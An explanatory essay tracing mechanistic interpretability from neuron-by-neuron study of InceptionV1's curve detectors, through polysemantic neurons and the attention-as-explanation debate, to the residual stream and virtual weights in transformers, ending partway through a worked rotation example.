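# From neurons to features: how residual-stream and superposition theory made transformers open to mechanistic interpretability

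## Reading convolutional networks neuron by neuron, up to 2020

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations produce a neural network's behaviour by studying its weights and activations. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, but nobody writes the procedure those numbers carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to a programmer trying to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code.

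Most of the early work dealt with convolutional networks that classify images. From 2018, a small group around Chris Olah, based at OpenAI by 2020, analyzed one such network a few neurons at a time and could explain in some detail what parts of it computed. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, were harder to analyze this way, and that difficulty led to new ideas about what the basic units of a network are. Much of the vocabulary for those ideas comes from the vision work.

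### Activations, weights and directions

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, the vector x, and produces another list, its activations h. In the simplest case it multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result separately:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron is one coordinate of h, and its row of W holds one weight for each input. An active input raises the neuron's total (excites it) if the weight is positive and lowers it (inhibits it) if the weight is negative. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative totals into zero, so the neuron's output is either zero or positive. Without some nonlinearity like this, the layers would multiply out to a single matrix, and a stack of them could do no more than one layer.

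The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector h, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and the dot product of a direction d with h measures how strongly the layer is active along d. Each neuron is also a direction, with weight one on itself and zero on the rest. Together, the n neuron directions form a basis, a set of axes that suffices to describe every activation vector. There are infinitely many other bases. For example, rotating the axes produces a new basis in which the same point has different coordinates.

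The nonlinearity is the reason to prefer the neuron axes. Suppose a layer of two neurons has the totals (3, −1) before ReLU, which turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, applying ReLU along the new axes and rotating back gives (1, 1) instead. The result depends on the axes, so the neuron axes are special to the network's computation and are not just a convention of the code. Later work calls them a privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted in *Softmax Linear Units* that applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that meaningful properties line up with neurons.

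A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in a grid over the image. The weight between two neurons depends only on their kinds and their relative position, so the same detector is repeated across the whole image. The grid of copies is a channel, and people who study vision networks usually call the whole channel "a neuron". The weights between two such layers form an array with four indices: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel.

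Transformers receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token position with a vector. They have two kinds of layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain neurons of the kind just described. They process each position separately and typically have four times as many neurons as their input vector has dimensions.

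### Finding what excites a neuron

Olah's group chose InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The obvious question about one of its neurons is which images make it fire.

One way to answer is to make such an image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the standard formulation as an optimisation problem:

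x* = arg maxₓ aᵢˡ(θ, x)

Here θ is the network's fixed weights, aᵢˡ is the activation of neuron i in layer l, and x is the image. In feature visualisation, the researcher starts from random noise, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, nudges all the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) showed in *Feature Visualization* that optimising an image only to activate a neuron mostly produces high-frequency noise, which the neuron responds to strongly but which looks like nothing real. They did not fully understand why, though layers that skip or pool positions seemed to be an important part of the cause. Much of the work in feature visualisation is preventing this noise. One method penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random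 before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes. A third restricts the search to images that are realistic according to a separate generative model, but then it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from that model.

The alternative is to run the training images through the network and collect those that activate the neuron. These dataset examples are real photographs and cover the whole range from weak to strong activation, whereas optimisation by default produces a single extreme. But things occur together in photographs. If a neuron fires for pictures of dogs on grass, the examples will not show whether the dog or the grass matters. An optimised image contains only what the optimiser added to raise the activation, so it separates what makes the neuron fire from what merely appears alongside it.

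The two methods can correct each other. For one neuron in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, plain optimisation produced something like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the results had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron detected fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

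### The curve detectors

The best-documented case is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, a fairly early layer. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), these neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and fall between features that were widely accepted and features that were disputed. Nearly everyone accepted that networks have edge detectors in their first layer, but many doubted that they have real detectors for ears or cars, and some researchers held that such networks rely mainly on texture.

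In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) separated several questions that the phrase "this neuron detects curves" leaves open. The neuron might respond to curves themselves or to something that occurs with them, and to curves in general or only to some. It might also have a second, unrelated function. The ten curve neurons might or might not cover all orientations together. They tested most of these questions on a single neuron, number 379 in mixed3b.

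Neuron 379 fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset. When the researchers sorted images by activation, the strongest ones contained curves that matched the neuron's feature visualisation, and weaker ones had curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Images near the firing threshold tended to contain straight lines, and the most strongly inhibiting images had curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Many of the top images were clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks rather than curves. To check, the researchers measured how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to 379's activation. Before ReLU, 379's value is a weighted sum over that layer, so each earlier neuron's contribution is its activation times its weight. The researchers rendered these contributions as images and found that the curves accounted for the activation.

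Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of opposing orientation and unrelated images. The labels matched activation strength well, and nearly everything that made the neuron fire strongly was a curve. But the neuron very rarely fires strongly, and most of the images he labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. The paper therefore gives no precision and recall figures, and instead weights each activation level by its size as well as its frequency. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and the contribution images did show faint curves in many pictures that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the same interpretation of the neuron that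 the labels were supposed to test.

Simple line drawings of curves gave a cleaner test, and they drove the neurons as high as 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited the neurons less, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the angle into an arc. When they rotated an image that excited one neuron, it gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started. One flaw was that changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

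Curve detectors were the showcase example of reading single neurons, but the family in mixed3b had no clean detector for two sizeable ranges of orientation. The researchers who described the family attributed this partly to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) returned to the layer with a newer method that looks for directions as well as neurons, and filled earlier gaps with additional curve detectors that the search of single neurons had missed.

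### From neurons to circuits

A researcher who has a reasonable idea of what two connected neurons detect may be able to interpret the weights between them. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared this to reverse engineering a compiled program, where one must name the values in the registers before the instructions make sense. Their diagrams use feature visualisations as the names.

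The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one. Olah and colleagues found that when the two have the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around them. At each point along the arc, an earlier neuron excites the later one when it detects a piece of curve that runs in the right direction there. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. For later detectors with other orientations, the whole pattern of weights rotates to match.

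In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how the large curve detectors of mixed3b combine into a large circle detector in the next layer, mixed4a. The curve detectors come in many orientations, but the circle detector doesn't depend on rotation because a circle looks the same however it is turned. A related circuit combines curves that face away from the centre. Two layers earlier, small curve detectors form a small circle detector in the same general way.

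Reading weights this way simplifies the network somewhat. In the relevant parts of InceptionV1, a narrow layer sits between the two groups of neurons, and the researchers multiplied the weights on either side of it together, which ignores one ReLU. Voss and colleagues called such products "expanded weights" and gave an example where they mislead. Some boundary detectors respond both to a change from coarse to fine texture and to the reverse, through separate intermediate neurons. The two routes cancel in the product, so the fine-texture inputs appear to have no influence, although they have a strong influence that depends on context. In practice, people also leave out a long tail of small weights, and Voss and colleagues did not know how much of the computation passes through them.

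An account of a circuit therefore needs a test, and circuits are small enough to allow one. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further. They discarded the learned weights of the curve circuit and set new ones by hand, using only their description of the algorithm. They then tested both sets of neurons on drawn curves and found that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. I think this is the strongest single result of the programme.

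A hand-built copy that behaves like the original shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves. As Olah and colleagues conceded, it does not rule out that the original neurons also do something else on rare inputs.

### Features, circuits, universality

*Zoom In* opened the group's Circuits series in the online journal Distill in March 2020. The essay generalised from such cases to three claims, which it labelled speculative.

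- **Features** are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, that is, to linear combinations of the neurons in a layer, and often simply to single neurons.
- **Circuits** are what features form when weights connect them. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, with features as its nodes and weights as its edges. Where the nodes are directions n₁ and n₂ instead of single neurons, the weight between them is n₁Wn₂ᵀ.
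- **Universality** means that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The definition of a feature already allowed for directions that are not neurons, but in practice the group worked with neurons wherever it could, based on what it described as thousands of hours spent looking at them. Besides curves, its evidence for circuits included a four-layer circuit that recognises dog heads. Separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right inhibit each other, then feed into neurons that respond to both. The weights also place the head on the correct side of the neck.

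Universality had the least evidence behind it. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and a few other low-level features in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, but they called this evidence anecdotal. In a modest experiment in their later work on equivariance, the group trained a network whose design forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. They found analogues of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors in it, although the network classified images very badly. Both kinds of evidence concern early visual features, which one would most expect different networks to share.

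### Conditions that favoured the method

Much of this depended on properties of convolutional vision networks. ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gave researchers more reason to study neurons than arbitrary directions, though they disagreed about how much more. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert cited Szegedy and colleagues, who had found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who had found neurons interpretable more often. In Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's own experience, random directions often looked interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. The neuron axes were therefore a good place to search, though nothing showed that they were the only one.

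The layout of the weights also helped researchers read these networks. A convolution orders its weights by relative position, so the connection between two neurons is a small picture in which a researcher can see a curve, whereas a connection in an ordinary layer is a single number. If two neurons are rotated copies of one detector, their weights should also be rotated copies, which researchers can check without any theory.

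People also read images quickly. Cammarata and Goh's team wrote that they had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance, from feature visualisations and dataset examples alone. They had expected a rigorous study of the family to take a week, but it took months to study ten neurons only a few layers from the input. Looking briefly at every neuron and studying a few carefully was a workable compromise as long as the brief look could be trusted, which required most neurons to have one meaning.

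### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated features. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed that it responds to cats, foxes and cars, and they took such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described it as a neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

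A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. The dog-head neuron, for example, fires for dog heads that face either way. Feature visualisations of neuron 55 count against the idea that it detects some hidden property shared by cats and cars. They contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and nothing that looks like a blend of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues granted that nobody can entirely rule out such a property.

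Polysemantic neurons cause the most trouble when one tries to read circuits. A weight between two neurons with one meaning each connects two features. If each neuron has five meanings, the weight could reflect any of 25 connections, and one can't distinguish them from its value alone. Neurons in bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into few, were polysemantic so often that Voss and colleagues preferred to skip over these layers by using expanded weights. They also suspected that small weights, which had been neglected, might play an important role because of polysemantic neurons.

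One circuit suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars, with excitatory weights for windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car neuron. The network had evidently separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and guessed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

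In 2020 they treated polysemantic neurons as a major challenge to the programme. They hoped either to "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each have a single meaning, or to train networks that do not have the problem, but they had no working method for either. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* called these neurons a roadblock for neuron-based circuit analysis.

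## Why the method failed on transformers, 2019 to 2022

Researchers who tried to read transformers one neuron at a time ran into two obstacles. Attention heads have no neurons, so the method could not be applied to them, and the attention patterns that people studied instead could be misleading. MLP layers do have neurons, but most were hard to capture in a single description. Progress on attention heads in 2021 did little to make these neurons easier to interpret.

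### Attention heads and their patterns

At each token position, a head gives a score s to every position it can draw on. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

The head then takes a vector vₜ, called the value, from each position and computes the weighted sum Σₜ αₜvₜ. A head attends to a token when it gives that token a large weight, and the weights together form the head's attention pattern. The score depends on two other vectors, a query from the position that receives the information and a key from the position that supplies it.

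No nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate of a query, key or value vector. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that these vectors therefore have no privileged basis, while MLP activations do. There is thus no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate of a key to correspond to a feature.

An attention pattern is easy to draw as a sentence with the heavily weighted words shaded, and many of these pictures make sense. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the attention heads of BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in missing words. Many heads attended to tokens a fixed distance away, to the delimiters between pieces of text, or broadly to the whole sentence. Others followed grammar with high accuracy, picking out the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns, or other mentions of the same person or thing.

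A pattern like this describes where a head attends, but many researchers also took it to mean that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the network's output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption, mainly on bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with one attention step on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic and finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

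For the first test they compared the weights with two such measures: the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, and the change in output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average correlation with gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Replacing the LSTM with a simpler encoder that handles each word separately raised both figures to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations because its state at any word can carry information about all the other words, so a large weight on the position of "waste" is not necessarily a weight on the word itself.

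Their second test changed the weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for adversarial weights α̃, which differ as much as possible from the original α but keep the prediction ŷ almost the same:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures the distance between two sets of attention weights and cannot exceed about 0.69. TVD (total variation distance) measures the change in the prediction, which the search limited to ε, set at 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the search found adversarial weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", with the same prediction. Patients with diabetes were an exception because a few telling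 words identify them, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), finding the correlation results convincing but objecting to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and many different weightings of 179 contributions can produce the same single score. The existence of such weightings does not show that any network would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

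They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained the LSTM with all attention weights fixed to the same value. On two news datasets its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both, on the ground that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight copies of the network from different starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the adversarial weights found there less impressive.
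- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's, with the loss TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b). Here a is the adversary, b is the original, KL is another measure of distance, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.
- **A simpler reader.** They imposed various attention weights on a small network that sees each word without its context. Weights that mark informative words should help it.

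The table shows the small network's F1 scores on the four remaining datasets. One of these, SST, contains single sentences from film reviews.

| Weights imposed on the small network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
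| Weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter, although on SST they beat equal weights by only 0.012. On three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were much less informative. But on all four, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries that predicted as well as the original with substantially different attention. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of how a network reached its output, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful one.

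So the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the premise of the debate, arguing that if the aim is to rank input words by importance, input saliency methods already exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still said the debate was unlikely to end soon.

Neither paper tested transformers, which have many attention layers, but the concern about mixed information applies to them too. After the first layer, the vector at a token position already contains information that heads have copied from other positions. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with only attention layers and described more exactly when an attention pattern is misleading. A head that acts alone is straightforward to interpret, but one that uses the output of an earlier head is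 harder.

The main example of what attention patterns leave out was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it. Its attention pattern shows this behavior, but not how the head finds the right place. It can do so only because a head in the previous layer has copied information about each token to the position after it. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would misunderstand what that earlier head is for.

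Large attention weights can also be nearly meaningless. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and that the value vector there is small, so the head copies very little. Some of BERT's attention to delimiters may be of this kind. Gradients are also an unreliable measure of a token's influence. When a head attends to one place with near certainty, small changes to the key barely change the softmax, so the gradient attributes almost no influence to the token that directed the head there. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed while computing their gradients, which leaves out a token's effect on attention altogether.

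### Several patterns per unit

MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, seemed closer to what the vision researchers had studied. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave an appealing account of them. Leaving out constants, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where f is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each neuron i has a row kᵢ of input weights, its key, and a row vᵢ of output weights, its value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.) The neuron is active to the degree that the input x matches its key, and it then adds that much of its value to the output. Geva and colleagues conjectured that keys detect patterns in the preceding text and that values promote words likely to come next.

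"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer and 65,536 in all. It sampled ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each neuron most. A graduate student in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

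The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65 to 80% of the examples, depending on the layer. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, such as a shared last word, while most from layer 10 upwards concerned meaning. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

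The patterns counted in the average of 3.6 are not necessarily unrelated meanings. Geva and colleagues printed all 25 examples for a neuron in layer 5, and 21 of them end in the word "press". Players press buttons, a celebrity talks to the press, and a wrestler performs a "Gorilla press". The annotator recorded two overlapping patterns, the word itself and the subject of news, and three examples fit neither. It is hard to tell whether this neuron has one meaning with some noise or several meanings that share a spelling.

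The study is good evidence that feed-forward neurons are not random, but it is a weaker test than the one the curve detectors passed. Only one person annotated each neuron. The study relied on the argument that three matching examples would be unlikely by chance, without a comparison with randomly drawn text. Most importantly, the 25 strongest examples from a very large corpus show only what activates a neuron most strongly, whereas Cammarata had labelled images across the whole range of activation.

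The evidence about neurons' outputs was weaker. The researchers converted each neuron's value into a ranking of next words and checked whether the top-ranked word matched the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. The rate then rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. A typical input also activated 10 to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it, so even a correct label for each neuron would leave much of the prediction unexplained.

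*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returned to this view of the layer and compared it with sparse autoencoders, a later tool for finding interpretable units.

### A meaning that changed with the dataset

Relying on the strongest examples is also risky because a unit can seem to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at which ones most activated a given unit in the final layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and were about historical events, and those from novels were about people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

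Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for single units, but in only 14% of the random sets. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

They traced the effect to several causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction as a whole means nothing. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one recording an average of 1.6 per set and another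 0.56.

Some directions kept a stable meaning across datasets. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This held for about a quarter of all unit-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still well above chance.

The units in this study were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates separately, so they are not neurons in the sense used for InceptionV1 or by Geva and colleagues. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions and found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets, about as often as for single coordinates, as expected for a vector without natural axes.

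The study therefore provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons have single meanings, but it does weaken the usual evidence that they do. Geva and colleagues took all their examples from Wikipedia, and some of the 3.6 patterns they found per neuron might well be replaced by others if the examples came from novels.

### Two thirds of the parameters

By 2021 Olah and several colleagues were at Anthropic, an AI company, and had turned from vision to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published that December, Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of the paper. They had found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons than about attention heads. The exception was neurons at about 5% of the model's depth, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

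This left most of the model unexplained. If the vector at each position has d dimensions, an attention layer has four d × d matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, or 4d² parameters. An MLP layer with 4d neurons has a d × 4d matrix going in and a 4d × d matrix coming out, or 8d² parameters. MLP layers therefore hold two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues added that less than the remaining third can be understood without the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

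Researchers had expected the neurons in MLP layers to be easier to interpret. An MLP layer has a privileged basis. It also has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass it, so there should be less need to pack several features into one neuron.

By June 2022 the group was calling MLP layers a major blocker. Elhage and colleagues reported that polysemantic neurons seemed more common in language models than in vision models. In blinded experiments, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only about 35% of the neurons in standard transformers. Black and colleagues (2022) independently found that typical neurons in language models were polysemantic.

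In a model with only attention layers, researchers can multiply the weight matrices together and describe the result without interpreting the intermediate activations. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this, so the group could not avoid the problem by ignoring neurons and needed to know what the activations represented.

### Transformers or text?

Language models differ from InceptionV1 in at least two ways: they are transformers, and they process text. Vision transformers make it possible to study these differences separately, because they use the same architecture on images. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token.

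Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues applied feature visualisation to vision transformers in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), using safeguards against noise much like those used on InceptionV1.

Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 models of several designs, and the results depended on which part of the network they visualised. For keys, queries and values, the method produced high-frequency noise, and the images from early and deep layers looked much alike. For neurons in the feed-forward layers, it produced recognisable images. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect gravel. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. Neurons in early layers responded to edges and textures, and those in later layers to parts and then whole objects, as in convolutional networks.

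They attributed the clear images from feed-forward neurons to the larger size of that layer. In the model they studied most, a feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, while keys, queries and values each have 768 dimensions, so the network may have to mix many concepts together in the smaller vectors. But of these units, only the feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis. Because these neurons have both advantages, the experiment cannot show which one explains the clear images.

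Either way, it is evidence against the idea that the transformer architecture itself makes MLP neurons unreadable. It also shows that keys, queries and values are hard to interpret with the method on images as well as on text, so the architecture does seem to cause the difficulty with attention.

Language in the training data doesn't seem to be enough to make neurons unreadable either. Ghiasi and colleagues included vision transformers trained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Some neurons in these models responded to abstract themes that the researchers could still recognise, such as music or death.

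The remaining difference is that the input is text rather than images, which might matter for a few reasons. An optimiser can improve an image step by step because pixels can change by small amounts, but words can't be changed gradually. Researchers therefore had to rely mostly on dataset examples, which have the weakness that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. It is also harder to see what activated a neuron in text. In vision transformers, activations stayed tied to particular patches until the last layer, but in the language model of Geva and colleagues, removing the last word of an example made less difference in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This suggests that neurons in the upper layers respond to something spread over the whole sentence.

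Language models may still pack more features into each neuron. Ghiasi and colleagues relied on visualisations, whereas the 35% figure came from a blinded count, so the two success rates are not comparable. A fair test would score neurons from image and text transformers by the same procedure. On the evidence up to 2022, text is a more likely cause of the difficulty in interpreting MLP neurons than the transformer architecture, but it is unclear how much of that difficulty came from the networks and how much from the tools.

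In 2021 Elhage and colleagues postponed the question. They trained small transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, and set out to explain those first.

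## The residual stream as a shared sum, 2021

Elhage and colleagues began by analysing how a transformer's layers pass information to each other, which leaving out the MLP layers did not change. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. They called the vector the residual stream. The usual name, "embedding", suggests a representation of the current word, but they believed parts of the vector often hold information about other tokens.

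The design is older than transformers. Elhage and colleagues traced it to highway networks and LSTMs, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and to residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer also adds its output to its input. ResNets apply a nonlinear function to the running sum, or do so whenever a layer uses it, while transformers keep the sum almost entirely linear. Most of the 2021 analysis depends on that linearity.

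### Splitting the sum

Let x₀ be the vector that the transformer looks up for a token. Counting attention and MLP layers separately, layer l computes Fₗ from the current stream and adds it:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(xₗ₋₁)

After n layers, the stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. The transformer multiplies it by an unembedding matrix U, which produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so

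U·xₙ = U·x₀ + Σₗ U·Fₗ(xₗ₋₁)

Each term shows how much one layer raises or lowers the score of each candidate token. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture little more than which tokens tend to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe the step as moving the unembedding inside the sum.

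The split covers only direct contributions. A layer may add nothing useful to the scores directly and still matter a great deal because a later layer depends on its output.

The MLP layers described earlier fit this form, with

F(x) = O·f(I·x)

where the rows of I are the neurons' input weights, the columns of O are their output weights, and f is the nonlinearity. Multiplying by I is called reading from the stream, and adding the result of O is called writing to it. Attention layers also read and write by matrix multiplication.

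Layer normalisation complicates the reading step. It keeps the numbers in a range that suits training, and the transformer applies it each time a layer reads:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean is linear, so one can fold it into the next matrix, along with γ and β. One cannot fold in the division by σ, because σ changes with x. But at a given layer and position, σ is a single number that scales every term of the sum equally, so one can still tell which component contributed most to what that layer reads. Contributions that reach the output through different sets of layers are harder to compare, because each set has its own scaling factors. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations and suggested that it might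 be worth training models with batch normalisation instead, because its scaling is fixed after training and can be folded into the next matrix completely.

### Virtual weights

The same expansion works for what any layer reads. Suppose layer l is an MLP layer whose neurons have activations aₗ, and layer m is a later one. Layer l writes Oₗ·aₗ. When layer m multiplies the stream by its input matrix, the part that came from layer l is

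Iₘ·(Oₗ·aₗ) = (Iₘ·Oₗ)·aₗ

The matrix Iₘ·Oₗ connects the neurons of layer l to those of layer m as an ordinary weight matrix would, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights. Each entry is the dot product of one neuron's output weights with another neuron's input weights. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and an earlier neuron writes (2, 1) to it per unit of activation. A later neuron with input weights (3, 1) receives 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 from it. Another with input weights (1, −2) receives 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0, so it does not read the earlier neuron, although both use the same two coordinates.

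The "expanded weights" that Voss and colleagues had computed for InceptionV1 were matrix products like virtual weights, but they ignored a ReLU between the two matrices. No comparable nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, so virtual weights are exact up to the factor σ. However, they describe only the direct path from layer l to layer m. A layer in between may also read layer l's output and pass on something computed from it, or cancel that output.

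### Rotating the stream

A transformer's residual stream could use different axes without changing what the model does. In two dimensions, let R be the rotation that takes (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). Suppose the embedding puts (5, 0) into the stream and a layer adds (0, 5), giving (5, 5). A later neuron with input weights (2, 1) receives 2·5 + 1·5 = 15.

Suppose we now rotate everything that touches the stream. The embedding becomes (3, 4) and the layer adds (−4, 3), so the stream holds (−1, 7). The neuron's input weights become (0.4, 2.2), and it reads 0.4·(−1) + 2.2·7 = 15, as before.

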